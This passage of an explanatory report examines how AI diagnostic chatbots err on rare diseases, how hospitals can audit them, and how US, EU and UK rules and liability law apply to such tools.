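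The safety review found other errors that a test in Boston or London might have missed. GPT-4o read "FGC", a local abbreviation for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". It also flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although somewhat lower readings are normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres.

Small audits can be falsely reassuring. Penda's quality team checked 100 cases from the first version and found no unsafe advice in the 99 it could assess. The later review of that version found potentially harmful advice in 7.8% of records. If both groups had used the same standard and the rate hadn't changed, the chance of finding none in 99 cases would have been about 1 in 3,000, so the independent reviewers probably used a stricter standard, or the tool's advice had changed. A hospital should therefore have outside doctors review some of the same cases as its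 own staff.

A safer way to start is to run the tool in "shadow mode", which records the model's advice without showing it to clinicians. The hospital can then compare the advice with what the doctors did and what happened to the patients. Penda used shadow mode for clinicians without access to AI Consult, to see which alerts they would have received.

The alerts alone did little at first. In the first month, the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved was only slightly lower among clinicians who could see the alerts than among those who could not. The share fell much further after Penda introduced coaching and told clinicians how they ranked against their colleagues.

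Rankings like these could also encourage automation bias. If about 4% of red alerts give bad advice, a clinician who follows every alert will sometimes make a good plan worse. Hospitals should therefore review a sample of the alerts that clinicians followed as well as those they ignored.

If a hospital tests a tool on a random sample of visits, the sample will contain hardly any patients with a given rare disease. The hospital could instead collect the records of patients it has already diagnosed, remove everything from the diagnosis onward and run the rest through the tool, as Chen and colleagues did with RaDaR. It could do the same for pregnant patients, patients on dialysis and those who take many medicines. It should repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the model, because an update can improve average performance and still make the advice worse for one of these groups.

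### Hazard warnings and incident reports

The patient safety nonprofit ECRI ranks the misuse of AI chatbots as the top health technology hazard of 2026. Its *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* describes one test in which ECRI asked a chatbot whether staff could place an electrosurgical return electrode, a pad that carries current away from the body during surgery, over a patient's shoulder blade. The chatbot wrongly answered that they could, and following that advice could burn the patient.

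The ranking is a warning based on expert judgement, not a count of injured patients. ECRI draws on incident investigations, reporting databases and device tests, according to its *Examining the Greatest Health Technology Threats of 2026*. The Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026* reports that ECRI tested only general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. The warning therefore doesn't show how safe OpenEvidence or other clinical tools are.

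ECRI advises hospitals to set up AI governance committees, train clinicians and regularly audit their tools. Training alone gives limited protection, as the trial in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* showed. A committee will help more if it can switch off a tool without waiting for proof that a patient has been injured.

In a separate list of patient safety concerns for 2026, ECRI ranks AI in diagnosis first and the failure to recognise and report harm fifth. Harm from diagnostic AI is harder to measure when staff don't recognise or report it. TechTarget reports that ECRI blames under-reporting on overly complex reporting systems and workplaces where staff don't feel safe speaking up. A doctor may be especially reluctant to report an error that began with a chatbot the hospital hadn't approved.

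Under-reporting makes a pattern of errors much harder to detect when the disease is rare. Suppose a group of hospitals treats 200,000 patients a year, and 20 of them have a particular rare disease. An AI tool misleads the doctors treating five of those 20, and staff recognise and report one such error in ten. There is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that the hospitals receive no report. If 50 similar groups pooled their records, they could expect about 25 reports, which might be enough to reveal a pattern.

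Incident records also probably undercount omissions. A nurse may well report that a woman with porphyria got worse within hours of receiving phenytoin. But if nobody orders the porphobilinogen test for the disease, nothing visible happens that day, and the hospital may never learn of the error.

Even one good report can reveal how an error happened, such as the software leaving an old diagnosis in the prompt or converting a dose wrongly. But incident records can't give an error rate, because they don't count the times the tool was used safely. They also can't show whether the doctor would have made the same mistake without AI. So a hospital shouldn't treat an absence of reports as evidence that a tool is safe for patients with rare diseases.

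ECRI's *Navigating the AI Diagnostic Dilemma* recommends documenting when AI informs a diagnosis. To investigate an error, a hospital would also need the name and version of the tool, the question it was asked, its full answer and what the doctor did next. After a patient was diagnosed with a rare disease, staff could use these records to check whether a model had missed the disease at earlier visits or had suggested it to a doctor who dismissed it.

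## Legal rules and responsibility for errors

In the United States, some software that advises doctors can be sold without a regulator checking it first. To qualify for this exemption, the software must let a doctor independently review the reasons for its advice, which is hardest when the disease is rare. European and British law have no such exemption, but a general chatbot may fall outside medical device law in all three places.

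### When software is a medical device in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating disease. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

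1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

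The exemption isn't absolute. The health secretary can withdraw it from software that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

The first criterion matters a great deal for rare diseases because the FDA counts a file of genetic variants as a pattern. DeepRare was much more accurate with such files than without them. If its developers sold both versions to American doctors, the version that accepts these files would be a device, while the other might be exempt. A doctor can still enter a single result from an authorised genetic test into exempt software, as in the FDA's example of a lung cancer mutation.

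For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that makers identify the intended patients, list the information the software uses, and explain in plain language how they developed and tested it. They should also disclose which groups of patients it hasn't been tested on, and the software should point out missing data. In one of the FDA's examples, a tool that ranks depression treatments fails the criterion because it doesn't provide the full study reports or identify the studies that best match the patient.

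At a town hall in March 2026, the FDA's Aneesh Deoras said that LLM-based software may pass this test if it sufficiently enables independent review (transcript, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026). A chatbot that answers from memory would probably have trouble passing, since it can't reliably identify where a recommendation came from. A tool that retrieves and cites its sources has a better chance.

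### The 2026 revision and urgent decisions

The FDA revised its non-binding guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the new treatment of single recommendations as a significant change. Under the 2022 version, software had to offer more than one option. The FDA now doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that gives only one option if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

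One of the FDA's examples is a tool that shows a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". This could be dangerous for people with rare diseases, which nearly always look improbable at first. The software also determines which alternatives are improbable, and it may be wrong. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not rank the right disease first on the DiagRare vignettes, it usually ranked that disease second or third, so a tool that showed only the first choice would have hidden it.

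The FDA is stricter about urgent decisions. It considers a doctor who must act at once unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, so software for such decisions fails the fourth criterion. The 2022 guidance dealt with urgency under the third criterion. Software that detects sepsis and sounds an alarm is a device, as is software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours.

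Cooley lists a recommendation that needs a response within about 24 hours as one sign that software is a device, which is a little too broad. Deoras said that some software that warns of harm within 24 hours can still avoid being classed as a device, and that use in acute care doesn't by itself make software a device. The classification depends on whether the doctor has enough time to consider the advice.

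### European rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no exemption for advice that a doctor can review. Software whose maker intends it to inform diagnosis or treatment is normally at least a class IIa device. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously worsen a patient's health or lead to an operation, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. In all three classes, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the device before it goes on sale.

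The EU's AI Act adds further duties. It treats an AI device as high-risk if device law requires that outside assessment. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore or reverse the output
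- stop the system safely.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires hospitals to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act requires two people to confirm certain biometric identifications, but it does not require a second doctor to confirm medical advice.

These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. In July 2026 the EU adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices. The original date for those products was 2 August 2027. The Act's list of stand-alone high-risk systems includes emergency patient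 triage, so a triage tool could face the December 2027 deadline.

The Act generally exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless the developer later significantly changes their design. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed a change under which most high-risk requirements would not apply directly to medical devices.

### The UK and the World Health Organization

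The UK has no general AI law like the EU's. Under rules that date from 2002, software counts as a medical device in Great Britain if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment. Makers have been able to place much decision-support software in the lowest risk class and certify it themselves. The regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, has planned to move more of this software into higher classes, and in 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on rules for AI in healthcare.

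The World Health Organization's 2024 guidance on large multi-modal models, which include today's leading chatbots, advises governments and developers but has no legal force. It recommends that governments assign an agency to assess and approve models intended for healthcare. It also calls for independent audits after release, with published results broken down by characteristics such as age and disability. Such audits could reveal errors that affect only some high-risk patients, if each group is large enough.

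### Two cases

The table shows how the rules apply to a general chatbot that a doctor consults about a rare disease and to a hospital tool that recommends treatment for an unstable patient.

| | General chatbot | Hospital tool |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Probably not a device, unless its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment and it fails one of the four criteria | Device, because the doctor has too little time for review |
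| EU | Probably not a device, but the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply | Device, probably class IIb or III, with high-risk duties from August 2028 |
| UK | Probably not a device, unless its maker gives it a medical purpose | Device |

Suppose the doctor treating the woman with porphyria asks a general chatbot what could explain her pain. Regulators decide whether the chatbot is a medical device by looking at what its maker intends, as shown by its labels and advertising, so the doctor's question doesn't make it one. OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" therefore matters legally. If a company advertised the same model to doctors as a diagnostic tool, a disclaimer would probably carry little weight. The same answer could therefore come from a regulated or an unregulated product, depending on how the company markets it.

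In the second case, a hospital tool reads the record of the woman with severe pre-eclampsia and unrecognised myasthenia, and recommends magnesium immediately. The FDA can require evidence that such a tool is safe and effective before it goes on sale, but that evidence may include no women with both conditions. Simpler software that warns of a dangerous combination can be exempt. The FDA's example is a warning against giving certain beta blockers to a patient with asthma. A hospital could therefore be using unregulated software to catch a regulated tool's mistake in recommending magnesium.

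### Can a doctor review advice on an unfamiliar disease?

The fourth criterion concerns what the software is intended to make possible, not how many errors doctors catch. In the FDA's examples of software that meets it, the professional has enough time and training to understand the guidelines or studies behind the advice. A family doctor who has never seen a case of porphyria may lack that training, and a very rare disease may have no guideline.

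Experiments suggest that access to sources gives limited protection. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, dermatology physicians answering dermatology questions usually gave up their own right answer when they thought a citation supported the tool's wrong one. Doctors working outside their own field might well do worse. In the study by Kwok and colleagues, annotators barely beat guessing even with a retrieved passage to check against. Both studies had limitations, but they measured the kind of checking that the criterion assumes.

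Omissions are a bigger problem for the legal test. A doctor can review the basis only for recommendations the software makes, so if a plan leaves out the porphobilinogen test, she has no recommendation to review. Yet omissions made up most of the potentially severe errors in NOHARM. The FDA acknowledges that automation bias includes failing to act because the software gave no prompt, but its advice to software makers deals mainly with explaining the recommendations their software does make.

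Independent review is more realistic when the doctor can check the advice without knowing the disease. If a model suggests porphyria, a urine test can largely confirm or rule it out. Advice on a seizure drug for a patient with porphyria is harder to check, though the doctor could look the drug up in a porphyria database or phone a specialist centre. A citation to a case report the doctor can't interpret helps much less.

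Regulators could measure how well doctors catch a tool's errors when they review its advice. The FDA tells makers that they may need usability testing, but Deoras said that the agency has no specific recommendations on what would be sufficient. A test could give doctors from outside the specialty a mixture of right and wrong advice and record how much of the wrong advice they reject. If a tool is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, 20 errors get through when specialists reject 80% of the wrong advice, and 70 get through when generalists reject 30%. The tool's documentation would be identical in both cases, so an inspector who read only the documents would miss the difference. The test would also have to count good advice that doctors reject, since a doctor who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

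### Who is responsible for an injury

Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells the doctor that phenytoin is safe in porphyria. She gives it, and the patient gets much worse. The patient could have claims against three parties:

- **The doctor.** The patient would normally have to show that the doctor fell below the standard of a reasonably competent doctor and that this caused the injury. Relying on a chatbot is a poor defence if a competent doctor would have looked the drug up.
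- **The hospital.** An employer usually answers for its employees' negligence. It can also be at fault itself, for example if it bought a tool without testing it or ignored reports of errors.
- **The developer.** The patient could argue that the software was defective or came with inadequate warnings. The developer would probably reply that the doctor made the final decision.

Designing software to meet the FDA's fourth criterion helps the developer's defense, because the more fully a tool explains its advice, the easier it is to argue that the doctor should have caught the error.

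A doctor might face liability for following wrong advice from software and scrutiny for dismissing a warning that proves right, according to *Who is responsible when AI makes a medical mistake?* by Sermo, a social network for doctors. A stored record of the exchange with the software could help the patient or the doctor, depending on what it shows.

There are few decided cases to go by. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2024, Michelle Mello and Neel Guha reported finding only 51 relevant US court decisions on physical injuries involving software, most of which did not concern modern AI. In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), a federal appeals court revived a claim that a badly designed hospital ordering system had contributed to a patient's injury, but the system was not an LLM. No reported judgment seems to have settled who pays when a doctor follows an LLM's wrong advice. *Raine v. OpenAI*,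 which Sermo suggests may clarify developers' responsibility, concerns a teenager's suicide and involves no doctor.

Patients would find it especially hard to win compensation for a missed rare disease. Courts usually ask whether competent care would more likely than not have prevented the injury. In the RaDaR trial, physicians without AI got most of the rare-disease cases wrong, even with internet search. If most competent doctors would also have missed the disease, the patient may be unable to show that her doctor was negligent or that better care would have changed the outcome. Some American states allow claims for a lost chance of recovery, but Britain's highest court rejected such a claim in a 2005 case about a delayed cancer diagnosis. A harmful dose of phenytoin is much easier to prove, so the threat of lawsuits probably gives developers more reason to prevent errors of commission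 than errors of omission.

European patients will soon find it easier to claim compensation from the developer. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which expressly includes software, covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. The patient must prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but not negligence. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the link, a court can presume it, provided the patient shows that it is likely.

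Doctors in the United States are asking for a liability shield from AI mistakes (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). In October 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) proposed a framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets indemnification clauses in contracts. These clauses can make a hospital or practice pay for claims against the software's vendor, so a hospital could have to pay for a defect it had no means of finding.

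The AMA represents physicians, who would gain from such changes, but its argument is reasonable when only the developer could have found the error. Protecting doctors from all liability would go too far, because they would have less reason to look up the phenytoin.

### Lighter or stricter regulation

Supporters of lighter rules argue that delay also harms patients. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that poorly calibrated rules could slow access to useful tools and discourage investment. NOHARM gives this argument some support, because physicians in that study wrote somewhat better care plans with AI.

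Critics also accuse the FDA of exceeding its powers in its 2022 guidance by imposing conditions with no clear basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Cooley adds that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single aerospace paper from 2004. That criticism of the citation is fair, but the randomised trial with planted errors in ChatGPT's advice showed that the concern is sound.

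Strict rules could backfire if they applied only to products sold for medical use. They could slow improvements to the clinical tools that did best in NOHARM or make those tools more expensive. Doctors might then turn to general chatbots, which face fewer rules and may give worse advice.

One argument for stricter rules is that developers are better able than doctors to find errors. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that healthcare provider groups have asked the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety of these devices because developers are best equipped to evaluate them. A developer can run thousands of test cases, while one doctor may see a given rare disease once in a career. Device makers must also report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA, but makers of exempt software do not have to, so rare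 patterns of harm from that software are even harder to detect.

The FDA is considering a different way to test these products. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on an approach that would judge risk by what the software does and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that the approach would also assess the software's competence somewhat as medicine assesses doctors. Comments closed on 19 October, and the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper does not propose or change any policy. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job.

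According to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), software for patients may need tighter controls because people with limited expertise are worse at recognising errors. The same reasoning applies to doctors working outside their field, who send many of the questions these tools receive. A competency test for rare diseases could therefore be valuable, but the paper covers only medical devices. Unless Congress or the FDA narrows the exemption, a tool that cites its sources to a doctor who can't judge them could still be sold without taking the test.
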